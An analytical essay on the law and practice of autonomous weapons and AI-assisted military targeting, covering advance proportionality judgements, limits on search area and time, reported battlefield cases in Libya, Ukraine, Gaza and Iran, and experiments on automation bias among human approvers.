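Commanders have several ways to make an advance judgement more reliable, and the same eight places show how well each works.

Commanders could base the decision on the worst case, treating every strike as if it might kill 16 people and launching only if staff could rule out the apartment block. This is safe, but in a city some possible strike will almost always be unacceptable, so the weapon would rarely be launched. The worst case must also be limited to what is reasonably foreseeable, because a school bus could conceivably pass any radar at any moment.

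Commanders could set one ceiling on civilian harm for each target in a class, for example five deaths per radar. NATO's sample table of time-sensitive targets has ceilings of this kind, but a person estimates the harm from each strike before approving it. A drone would have to make that estimate itself, and its sensors can't count the people inside a building. The ceiling could also become outdated. Five deaths might be acceptable for the first radar but excessive for the fourth, if aircraft can already get through by then.

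Some crude limits on the harm a drone can do still work when its recognition software fails, because they don't depend on what the drone can sense. A smaller warhead reduces how many people one strike can kill, and a drone with a single warhead can't strike twice.

Finally, commanders could use the weapon only where there are no civilians. With the apartment block outside the search area, the expected harm falls to almost nothing, and the commander no longer needs a precise estimate of the military advantage. This is the strongest of these measures, and the ICRC wants to make it a general rule. The ICRC says forces already use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. But the measure does not prevent indirect harm, such as a severed cable, and it works only while the area stays free of civilians.

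Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, has argued that an advance assessment of proportionality works only for planned missions by weapons that do not loiter. His argument deserves to be taken seriously because planning gives staff time to study the places where the weapon might strike, and a weapon that flies straight to its search area and attacks at once leaves little time for those places to change. Trumbull's weapon loiters for a day over country that includes towns, so it is hard to see how anyone could judge its strikes in advance.

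As a general rule, though, the argument excludes too much. A ship's defensive gun may wait for hours in open sea and then fire at a missile that nobody had planned for. Its commander can still judge proportionality beforehand, because hardly any of the gun's possible strikes would harm civilians. A missile that doesn't loiter can be impossible to assess if it searches a crowded road for even ten seconds. Loitering matters because it gives the surroundings time to change, which is a much greater problem over a road than over empty sea.

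### How long an empty area stays empty

Information about an area becomes less reliable as time passes. In an addendum to its report, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) recorded one view that human judgements must be close in time to an attack to be meaningful. How close depends on how quickly the relevant facts can change.

Suppose a patrol confirms that an area contains no civilian vehicles. If vehicles then enter at random, at an average of *λ* per hour, the chance that none has entered *t* hours after the check is e^(−*λt*). An average of one vehicle every two hours gives a *λ* of 0.5. A busier area, with four roads that each carry that much traffic, would have a *λ* of 2.

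| Time since the check | Chance that no vehicle has entered: one road | Chance that no vehicle has entered: four roads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 92% | 72% |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 37% |
| 1 hour | 61% | 14% |
| 2.5 hours | 29% | less than 1% |

If the commander wants at least a 90% chance that the area is still empty, the information is reliable for about 13 minutes with one road and about 3 minutes with four. The commander therefore has to set area and time together. A larger area usually has more ways in, so the same information becomes unreliable sooner.

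The period begins at the last check, not when the drone is activated. If the drone takes 20 minutes to reach the area with one road, the chance that the area is still empty has fallen to about 85% before the search begins. Real traffic is also less regular than this calculation assumes. Vehicles arrive together when a curfew ends or a town evacuates, and nearby fighting may cause such a rush.

The weapon won't necessarily hit every vehicle that enters the area. If it mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for targets and assesses each vehicle once, the chance of a wrong attack in the area with one road is about 2.5% after two and a half hours. Reliable knowledge of the weapon can therefore justify a longer search. But the 2% rate has to hold in the terrain and on the day of the attack, and it doesn't include the risk to civilians who are driving past a real target when the weapon strikes.

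Information about the enemy goes out of date too, as when the tank drives on after scouts have seen it. Deveraux describes a version of the Tomahawk missile that the US Navy developed in the 1980s to attack ships beyond the horizon, but never fired at an enemy. When the missile arrived, it switched on its radar and searched the whole area that the target could have reached by then. The search made up for old information about the target's position, but it required more information about other ships.

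### Limits on area, time and number

This is why proposals for regulating autonomous weapons so often include limits on area, duration and number of attacks. Staff have less to find out about a smaller area, and the area has less time to change during a shorter period. Limiting the number of attacks contains the damage if the commander's information was wrong, though it doesn't make each attack more accurate. If the software mistakes a type of farm vehicle for a missile launcher, a drone with a single warhead destroys one vehicle, but fifty drones with the same software might destroy dozens before anybody notices.

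American defence leaders have acted on similar concerns. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition was a small weapon designed to search an area for vehicles and attack those it recognised. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence cited by Deveraux, wrote that tests were successful but leaders never fielded the weapon. They thought the risk of hitting the wrong things was too high, especially with a larger search area or a longer mission.

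Deveraux wants staffs to complete a checklist for each mission, covering flight paths, the areas where the weapon may attack, and how long it may operate without human contact. Staffs would also restrict the types of target and explain why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon. The checklist would be stronger if it also required staffs to record when someone last checked the area for civilians and how soon that information will go out of date.

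Two of Deveraux's examples show why. In one, drones circle over a stretch of land as an "aerial minefield" and attack only armoured or tracked vehicles within set boundaries. The commander can switch them off to let friendly or neutral traffic through, which is an improvement on ordinary mines. In the other, drones watch an enemy supply route and may attack whenever three or more vehicles appear together. An aid convoy or three families fleeing in their cars would meet that condition. Deveraux suggests limiting the hours of operation to fit the army's own offensives, but those may be the hours when civilians flee.

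Deveraux also accepts that such strikes might happen without anyone knowing at the time. The commander then can't tell whether a mistake has occurred, whether survivors need protection, or whether the next strike would still bring a military advantage. If the weapon has to stop after a set number of attacks, people have a chance to find out before it continues.

All these limits make a weapon that searches less useful militarily, because its main advantage is that commanders can use it when they know little about where the enemy is. Commanders can recover some of that advantage by dividing a long search into short ones. In the area with one road, six ten-minute searches cover the same hour as one continuous search, and a civilian vehicle is just as likely to arrive. But if someone checks the area before each search, the commander can learn about the vehicle and delay the next search until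 the vehicle has left.

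## Targets of opportunity

A drone sent to find missile launchers might pass over a fuel convoy, or over a radar that staff have been trying to locate. Armed forces call these targets of opportunity, meaning targets identified or selected too late for deliberate targeting. Human crews have long attacked them under orders that leave much to their judgement, but the same orders can have very different results when a machine carries them out.

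### What staff could have approved in advance

NATO doctrine and Sari distinguish three situations, which differ in how much work staff have already done on the target.

Sometimes staff know the target but haven't been able to find it. Suppose a particular missile launcher has been on the joint target list for a month. Staff have identified it and decided that it is a lawful target, and they lack only its position and surroundings. A commander can therefore approve most of the attack beforehand, as with NATO's on-call targets, and a pilot who finds the launcher has to judge only what is near it. A drone that selects its own targets has a further problem, because its target profile usually describes a type of launcher, not a particular one. If the enemy has ten launchers of that type, the drone may strike any of them, so approving an attack on one in effect approves an attack on all ten.

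In other cases staff identified an object earlier but did not choose it for attack, and their reason matters. If they left a fuel depot out of the plan only because they had too few aircraft, they could sensibly approve it in advance as a target for any weapon left over. But they may have passed over the depot because refugees were sheltering beside it, or because their own army would need the fuel after an advance. NATO requires staff who restrict a target to record what the restriction is, how long it lasts and who may lift it. A drone that recognises fuel tanks can't take account of a restriction unless someone loads it into the drone. For a depot, staff can load the coordinates as a zone where the drone must not attack. A zone doesn't reliably protect a vehicle they want to spare, perhaps because they are listening to its radio, since the vehicle can drive out of it.

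A target can also be a complete surprise. NATO doctrine says that staff then need resources to develop, validate and prioritise it. They can't do this in advance for an object they don't know exists, so advance approval can cover only its class, and only if someone expected that class. For example, staff may expect enemy air-defence vehicles without knowing that a particular one exists. If the enemy brings up a kind of vehicle for which nobody has made a profile, the weapon will either not react to it or misclassify it.

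### How commanders authorise a crew

Crews can attack some unplanned targets without asking anyone, because commanders have already given permission. The broadest permissions are standing rules of engagement, which apply until a commander changes them. They generally let troops defend themselves against an actual or imminent attack. In a war, higher command may also declare the enemy's forces hostile, which lets troops attack members of those forces even if they have done nothing threatening. NATO's targeting procedures do not cover self-defence or close combat.

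Lists of time-sensitive targets are narrower. The US Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* describes a time-sensitive target as a target or set of targets that the joint force commander has validated and that needs an immediate response, either because it is valuable and fleeting or because it endangers friendly forces. NATO uses the term "component critical target" for a target that is urgent for only one part of the force, such as one that the air commander needs destroyed quickly but the task force commander hasn't listed as time-sensitive.

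Someone must still hold the authority to approve each attack. NATO lets commanders delegate this authority after they have considered the kind of target, the risk, the weapon and the likely collateral damage. They can't delegate it for sensitive targets, which need review at the strategic or national level.

A kill box is an area in which commanders have relaxed the rules on coordinating attacks. ALSSA, a centre that writes shared manuals for the US armed services, describes two types. In a blue kill box, aircraft may attack ground targets without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up. A purple kill box combines air attacks with fire from the surface, such as artillery. The first shared manual on kill boxes, published in 2005, drew on lessons from the invasion of Iraq. The current one, from October 2022, is not public.

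A kill box reduces the risk that aircraft and friendly ground forces will interfere with each other, and it saves the crew a call to headquarters. Despite its name, it doesn't make everything inside it a target, so the crew must still identify each target and comply with the rules of engagement.

Armed reconnaissance is the human mission that most resembles an autonomous search. A crew flies over an assigned area or along a road without a particular target in mind and attacks suitable targets it finds. It may do so inside a kill box, where it needs even less contact with headquarters.

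### What a pilot adds

A commander who sends a pilot on armed reconnaissance specifies a class of targets and an area, and leaves the pilot to judge each case. A weapon can receive the class as a profile and the area as coordinates, but the judgement is much harder to pass on because it includes noticing things that nobody thought to list. A pilot looking for enemy trucks may see one with mattresses tied to its roof and conclude that it is carrying a fleeing family, although the orders don't mention this sign. The pilot can also ask a controller, circle for a better view or decide that the truck isn't worth the risk, and can explain the decision afterwards.

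Pilots can also misjudge targets. In April 1999, NATO aircraft searching for Yugoslav military vehicles in Kosovo attacked a refugee convoy near Gjakova and killed about 70 civilians. A committee that reviewed the bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal noted how hard it is for crews flying fast at high altitude to distinguish military from civilian vehicles. It also found that the crews stopped attacking once they became aware of the civilians.

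A drone has no crew to protect, so it could have flown lower, and with a good enough camera it might have avoided the mistake. But if it had mistaken the tractors for military vehicles, it would have stopped only if its designers had given it some way to discover the error. An order to attack enemy vehicles in a certain box seems complete because the people who receive it fill in much that it leaves out. When staff write the order for a machine, they have to supply what is missing or limit the mission so that the machine doesn't need it.

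### A launcher hunt that finds something else

Suppose a drone with a camera and a single warhead is searching for missile launchers. After an hour it has found none and has fifteen minutes of battery left. Its software then matches a vehicle to a type of air-defence system. The vehicle is 60 metres from a farmhouse.

The drone can recognise an air-defence vehicle only if someone gave it a description of such vehicles before launch. With only a launcher profile, it would fly past the vehicle or mistake it for a launcher. Staff therefore have to decide before the flight what the drone should do if it finds one, and they have four main choices.

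One option is for the drone to ignore the air-defence vehicle. This requires the least preparation, because the commander approved an attack on launchers and the drone attacks only launchers. Staff still have to plan the end of the flight so that the drone returns or disarms itself and doesn't come down in a village with a live warhead. The military drawback is that the vehicle may shoot down an aircraft the next morning, and a commander who loses a crew this way will probably want to give the next drone a wider order.

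If the drone reports the target and waits for approval, it needs a working link, and someone with authority to approve the attack has to be available before the battery runs out. That person can find out what the drone can't, such as whether the farm is inhabited or whether friendly troops have captured the vehicle. Transmitting may reveal the drone's position. Most importantly, the drone should treat silence as a refusal, because if it attacks after two minutes without an answer, a jammed link has the same effect as an approval.

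*The weapon may attack if the commander approved the class.* Someone must have decided before launch that air-defence vehicles in this area are lawful targets and worth a warhead that day. Approval to attack launchers is not enough. A commander might accept considerable harm to civilians to destroy a launcher that is about to fire on a city, but much less to destroy an air-defence vehicle on a day when no aircraft will fly nearby. The class therefore needs its own limit on civilian harm. Staff must also know whether their own forces use the same type of vehicle. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both operate the Soviet-designed Buk.

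The order might give only a general rule, such as to attack anything that threatens friendly forces, or any military object of sufficient value. A pilot can work with such an order, but a drone would have to judge the threat or the value by itself. Self-defence is a weak basis for letting the drone attack. If a vehicle's radar locks on to a crewed aircraft, the pilot may be entitled to fire back, but NATO's exemption of self-defence from its targeting procedures covers the defence of personnel, and the drone carries none. Preventing the loss of a drone would hardly justify endangering a family in a farmhouse.

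The best order for this vehicle is to report it if the link works and otherwise leave it alone. An attack without a link would be defensible only if staff had approved air-defence vehicles as a class and kept the drone away from buildings. They can keep it away without relying on its camera by loading a map and forbidding attacks within, say, 200 metres of any house.

Such a rule excludes about 0.13 square kilometres around each isolated house. In a search area of 100 square kilometres, it would rule out at most 13% of the ground if there were 100 scattered farms, and up to 63% if there were 500. It therefore suits thinly populated country, but it does not protect people in tents or on the road.

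### Substitute targets and groups of weapons

If the drone attacks the air-defence vehicle, it has substituted one target for another. Staff can also plan substitutes individually. Some cruise missiles can carry the coordinates of several alternative targets, and an operator can redirect the missile in flight. If staff have studied each alternative, the missile makes no choice of its own. But if the alternatives are types of object, as they can be for the SPICE-250 glide bomb, each type needs its own approval, for the same reason as the air-defence vehicle near the farm.

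An unsuccessful search should also make people more cautious about substitute targets. Suppose staff expected about 20 launchers in the area, and a drone that recognises 90% of launchers has searched all of it without finding a match. Independent errors would practically never make it miss them all. The launchers have left, they are well hidden, or the intelligence was wrong, and in each case the area differs from the one staff assessed when they approved the mission. A pilot would probably wonder what else had changed, but a drone with a fixed match threshold would go on to the next type on its list and end its flight acting on information that had just proved unreliable.

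When an expensive drone can't return, a commander may prefer striking any lawful target to wasting the drone. But the drone's price is not part of the military advantage of destroying a supply truck, so it shouldn't increase the civilian harm anyone accepts to destroy that truck.

Weapons that attack as a group can divide targets among themselves. This matters little if people have already chosen every target, such as each vehicle in a column, but it has more serious effects when the drones are also searching. Suppose six drones look for launchers in an area that contains four, and each may attack only a target that no other drone has claimed. If four drones destroy the launchers, the other two will keep searching, and anything they attack will be a false match. Staff who aren't sure how many targets there are might therefore do better to send fewer drones, or to have the group stop after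 a set number of attacks.

The drones also need radio contact with each other to share out targets. Without it, if six drones each pick one of three launchers at random, there is about a one in four chance that at least one launcher escapes while several drones dive at the same vehicle. Later strikes on the same place may hit people who have come to help the wounded. Jamming is one of the main reasons for letting drones act on their own, but it can also cut the links they need to share out targets.

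### Battlefield evidence

Evidence about autonomous search is hard to interpret because a wreck or a video of a strike seldom shows whether a person or the machine chose the target. Many drones can now complete an attack after losing contact with their operator. This is a much more limited ability than finding a new target without an operator, although news reports may call both "autonomous".

The best-known early case is the Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the UN panel's wording. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 attacked convoys and retreating soldiers, so it did not attribute any particular strike to the Kargu-2. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", which describes how they were set up but doesn't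 establish that one found and struck a target in that way. An operator can also fly the Kargu-2 manually.

Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* mentions remnants of the drone found in Libya. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone. The case shows that the drone was present and that the panel believed it had an autonomous mode, but it is poor evidence that anyone used that mode in combat.

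The Lancet is a Russian loitering weapon that has hit many vehicles in Ukraine. Its manufacturer has advertised automatic target recognition, but an operator can also pick the target from the drone's video. Footage of a Lancet hitting a gun is good evidence of the hit, but not of whether a person or the software selected the gun.

The most widespread practice in Ukraine is what soldiers call target lock. According to *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN that draws on a Business Insider report, a person chooses a target and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software. The drone then follows the target and can complete the attack if jamming cuts the link to the operator. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business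 Insider that steep dives can also break the connection, and that all the systems now on the battlefield still involve people to a large extent.

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, went somewhat further. Ukraine said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected targets. It reported hitting 41 aircraft. If so, those drones completed parts of the attack alone, but people had chosen the bases and could expect military aircraft to be there.

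A test near Bakhmut seems to have been a real search for unknown targets. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, described it about two years later. The news site Glavcom, citing a New Scientist article, reports in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* that ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres and then searched part of the front in a "Terminator" mode. They were programmed to destroy whatever their recognition software detected. The operators saw no video and couldn't intervene. Piloted drones sent afterwards showed several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

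There is no recording of the attack, and the account comes from the head of a company that makes such drones. Even if the quadcopters killed the soldiers, an inspection afterwards couldn't show whether any of them had been wounded or had tried to surrender. Kokhanovskyi said Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, which is why nobody used the method on a larger scale. He also said officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the prohibition.

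Ukraine has since tested systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister. Fedorov said they attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians, the news site Censor.net reports in *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*. This claim comes from one side in the war, and such claims are difficult to check when nobody is watching the system.

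### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The most detailed evidence concerns a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. The drone belonged to a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian investigators said the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and contained small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. In the computer's memory, they found terrain images that could keep a drone on course and code that they believed showed what kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

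The code is the strongest of these findings, and it was Ukrainian experts who examined it. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a drone without an antenna might be following a programmed route. The computer shows that the drone could run recognition software, but not that the software chose a target. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed module was its product, but it sells the same module to students and start-ups.

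The reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in their article. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings are confirmed, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

Even by the investigators' account, people directed the drone to a particular petrol station rather than letting it search the city for targets. The software was to pick the exact object to hit there, probably a propane tank. People had selected the target if it was the station, with the machine choosing only where to hit it, but if the target was the tank, the machine selected it from a class of objects within a very small area. A state could use either description, because the UN group's exclusion for specific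 targets does not specify how large a target may be.

The distinction made little difference to the victims. The drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. The deaths resulted from the decision to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city and from the drone's failure to fly around a building, not from software mistaking a person for a tank. More accurate target recognition would not have prevented the decision or the crash.

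The evidence is solid that drones complete attacks on chosen targets without a link to an operator, and fairly good that Russia has tested drones that pick an object within a chosen place. The evidence that drones search a wider area for whatever targets are there comes mostly from statements by companies and officials. These wars provide very few cases for judging whether such searches work.

### What commanders gain and lose

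The military argument for autonomous search rests on more than those cases. If the enemy jams the link, a weapon that needs permission for each target can't attack anything new. Mobile targets also often leave before staff finish their checks. Suppose a rocket launcher drives off five minutes after firing. If the drone's report takes one minute to reach headquarters and staff need six more to approve an attack, the launcher will be gone. A drone that selects its own targets may hit it in time. Autonomous search could also let an army with few operators use more drones at once, which matters to Ukraine because its enemy is larger.

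Commanders can get some of these advantages without letting a machine choose the target. Target lock already deals with jamming at the end of an attack. Staff can also save time by delegating approval to a lower level, as they do for time-sensitive targets. Autonomous search helps most when the link fails before anyone has seen the target and the target will soon be gone. According to Glavcom, Anthony King, who studies war at the University of Exeter, argues that human control is still more effective at this stage of the war, as well as ethically preferable.

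A commander who delegates target selection to a drone may learn only afterwards what it attacked. Near Bakhmut, people had to send more drones to find out what the first ones had done. In the launcher hunt, staff might see an explosion on a satellite image and not know whether the drone had hit a launcher, an air-defence vehicle or a tractor. If they don't find out before the next launch, they can't correct a faulty target profile in time.

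Commanders will also be tempted to approve more in advance. After the launcher hunt, someone will suggest adding air-defence vehicles to the list, then guns, fuel trucks and command vehicles. Each addition may look reasonable, but the errors add up. In the earlier example of 180 lorries, a launcher profile that wrongly matched 2% of them led to an average of 3.6 wrong attacks. Five profiles with the same error rate could lead to as many as 18 if each one wrongly matched different lorries. A fuel truck is also much harder to tell from a civilian vehicle than a launcher is, so later additions are likely to cause more errors than the first.

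An unplanned strike can also escalate a conflict, and armed forces' procedures for human crews take this into account. The US Air Force sets aside targets if striking them may have "adverse political ramifications", and NATO keeps sensitive targets for higher approval. These safeguards depend on someone knowing which object the force is about to hit. A radar that matches a drone's target profile may have advisers from a third country working inside it, or it may help to warn the enemy of a nuclear attack. If the drone destroys a warning radar, the enemy might take this as preparation for a nuclear strike, even though the drone had only matched a signal.

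In September 2018, Syrian air defences firing at Israeli jets hit a Russian reconnaissance aircraft and killed the 15 people on board. Russia blamed Israel and within weeks supplied Syria with more advanced missiles. Although people had chosen the target, the mistake still caused a dispute between states that were not at war with each other. If a weapon searches for its own targets, even the government that launched it might not know at first whether it was responsible for a strike. That government could honestly call the strike an accident, but the other side would have little reason to believe it.

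A drone without a link also can't respond to political changes during its flight. If a ceasefire begins half an hour after launch, headquarters can recall a crewed aircraft but not the drone. Commanders can reduce this danger by keeping flights short, ending the search area well before a border and excluding target classes that might belong to nuclear forces or third countries. Each limit also rules out some targets that a pilot on armed reconnaissance could have attacked.

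## When a machine proposes the target and a person approves it

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Unlike a drone that searches for radars, these missiles flew to a place that people had approved in advance. But US records still listed the site as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force.

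A person can approve an exact target while knowing very little about it. Decision-support systems increase this risk because they can produce names and coordinates faster than anyone can study them.

### What goes in and what comes out

The Maven Smart System shows users its combined data on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the data can include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels the software puts on objects. A user can click on a labelled object, compare the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, and order a strike from the same screen.

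The Decoder, citing the Washington Post and the Guardian, reports that in Iran, Maven also ranked targets and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. The person approving a target in such a system can look up a great deal of information, but can also approve it after seeing only a label, a rank and the automated legal assessment.

The Israeli system Habsora, or "the Gospel", turns surveillance data into lists of buildings and other structures to attack. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites media reports that the targets include tunnels and the family homes of suspected militants.

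Lavender rates people. Human Rights Watch pieced together how it probably works from a 2023 presentation and a 2021 book by two Israeli intelligence officers:

1. Engineers start with people whom the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group.
2. The software looks for characteristics that these people share in surveillance data.
3. It searches for the same characteristics in the rest of the population and gives each person a score.
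4. Officers decide how high a score must be before a person can become a target.

The book's examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. In a war, many civilians flee their homes and lose their phones, so these signs become much less informative. According to Fortune (2024), Israel also trained Lavender on data about some civil defence workers. If so, the software may have learned to give high scores to people like them.

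A score of 90 out of 100 means that a person closely resembles the people in the training data, not that there is a 90% chance the person is a militant. An approver who sees only the score can't tell whether it comes from an intercepted order to fire rockets or from a chat group.

### What is known about Gaza

Most public claims about how officers used Lavender come from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 based on accounts from anonymous intelligence officers. One officer described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man (quoted in Longreads, 2024). The officers reportedly were not required to examine the raw intelligence. Fortune, which could not verify the sources, reports that they also said Lavender listed up to 37,000 people at one point and that Israeli intelligence knew it was only 90% accurate.

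The 90% accuracy figure could mean that nine in ten people on the list were militants, in which case about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. It could also mean that the software classified 90% of all people correctly. If 30,000 of a million adults were militants, the software would then mark 27,000 militants and 97,000 other people. The first meaning is more likely, since the reported list was much shorter than 124,000.

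The Israeli military denies much of this. International Business Times' *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports that the military said it does not use an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives" and described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets, according to the AI Incident Database, although it had earlier acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets quickly.

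The first denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which an officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The claim about seconds is weaker, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, consider it probably incorrect given later reporting by the Washington Post. They think Lavender's use reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required. That offers little reassurance, because if commanders accept less certainty from the software, its results need more careful checking.

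Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, or eight weeks for 20 people working full-time. Even a list this long would not have forced officers to decide in seconds, because attacking more slowly or assigning more people would have given them more time for each check.

### The strikes on Iran

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is about 340 a day. The first day's 1,000 targets average one every 86 seconds, but that average is not a measure of how long anyone spent on each decision, because many people work at once and some targets were on file long before the war. There is no public error rate. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss with Al-Monitor (2026) how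 Maven performed in the war.

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) is the fullest account of the Minab strike and includes Bloomberg's interviews with unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

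Staff entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in earlier wars, but much of that work now took minutes. Some staff at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

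The Pentagon had also cut Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not mandatory.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly cautions that none of this shows AI independently deciding to attack a school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that in October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its findings.

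Petraeus is probably right, but having a person make the final decision didn't protect the school. The original error was in a record made by people, and the faster process left less chance to find it. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed in its legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence".

### Do people accept whatever the machine recommends?

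Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. The officials' account of Minab suggests the second mistake. Researchers have also found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point a simple task. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated civilians from nine countries.

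In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2% for civilians. Military training may explain the difference, but the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The experiment also couldn't test whether people miss problems when the machine gives no warning.

*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) highlights a larger study, which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), by one of the researchers, reports that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed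 information. The researchers found no automation bias. But knowing which source people trust more doesn't tell us whether they would notice that a target was wrong.

In a 2024 experiment, 81 Australian officer cadets watched film clips and decided whether to shoot an approaching person. Some clips had labels like those recognition software produces. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that the labels made no detectable difference, whether right or wrong (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the cadets could see the person for themselves.

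An earlier study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), gave a more worrying result. In it, 135 people briefly saw a series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to remember how one was marked. A robot disagreed at random with half of their answers. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their accuracy in those cases was 53.8%, compared with 72.1% for their first answers.

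These results probably differ in large part because some participants could check the advice and others could not. The Australian cadets could look at the person on the screen, and in the easier rounds the West Point cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, but Holbrook's participants could not look at the marked images again. Expertise may matter too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and all four had tested experts on tasks from their own field.

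High stakes don't reliably make people more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a non-military experiment, participants tended to defer more to wrong AI advice when the stakes were higher, the opposite of the Israeli result.

An officer who sees only a Lavender score is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants. A Maven user who looks at a recent satellite image is closer to the position of the Australian cadets. Neither group had to approve hundreds of targets during a war, so the experiments can't settle how tired officers under pressure would behave.

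### Has the approver selected the target?

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI can turn hours of work into seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). A person's approval of a proposed target formally satisfies the UN group's subparagraph 1A, which requires personnel to determine the specific target.

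It is less clear whether the person who approves a target has really selected it. If the software reduces 10,000 possible targets to 50 and an officer approves all 50, the officer never considered the other 9,950. War on the Rocks (2026) similarly argues that AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander realises there was a choice.

A person's approval can be meaningful even if they never see the candidates the machine rejected, since human staffs also send commanders short lists. If selection is a chain of filters, as Sari argues, the approver takes part in it only if they apply a filter that some proposals could fail. Checking that a target is male is such a filter, but it can't reveal that the software has wrongly marked a man as a militant.

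If one in ten proposals is wrong and approvers reject only one in a hundred, they approve nine in ten of the wrong targets even if every rejection is correct. A low rejection rate could also mean the system is very accurate, so an armed force would need to know the system's error rate to tell whether approvers are missing errors.

### A named man and an unknown warship

One commander approves a strike on a named man because the man has a high score and his phone is at a certain house. This commander knows exactly whom the strike is meant to kill. Another commander sends a weapon into the patrolled area of sea from the earlier example, where only enemy warships can trigger it, without knowing which ship it will hit.

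Suppose nine in ten people with such a score are militants, and a phone is with its owner nine times in ten. If these chances are independent, there is only an 81% chance that a militant is where the commander expects one. The commander also doesn't know who else is in the house. The second commander can be much more confident of hitting a lawful target and of not hitting civilians.

This comparison favours the second commander because that commander knows so much about the area. Reversing the amount of knowledge gives the opposite result:

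| | The commander knows a lot | The commander knows little |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific target** | A bridge that staff have studied for weeks | A name with a high score |
| **Target class** | Warship radars in a patrolled area of sea | Vehicles of a certain shape on a busy road |

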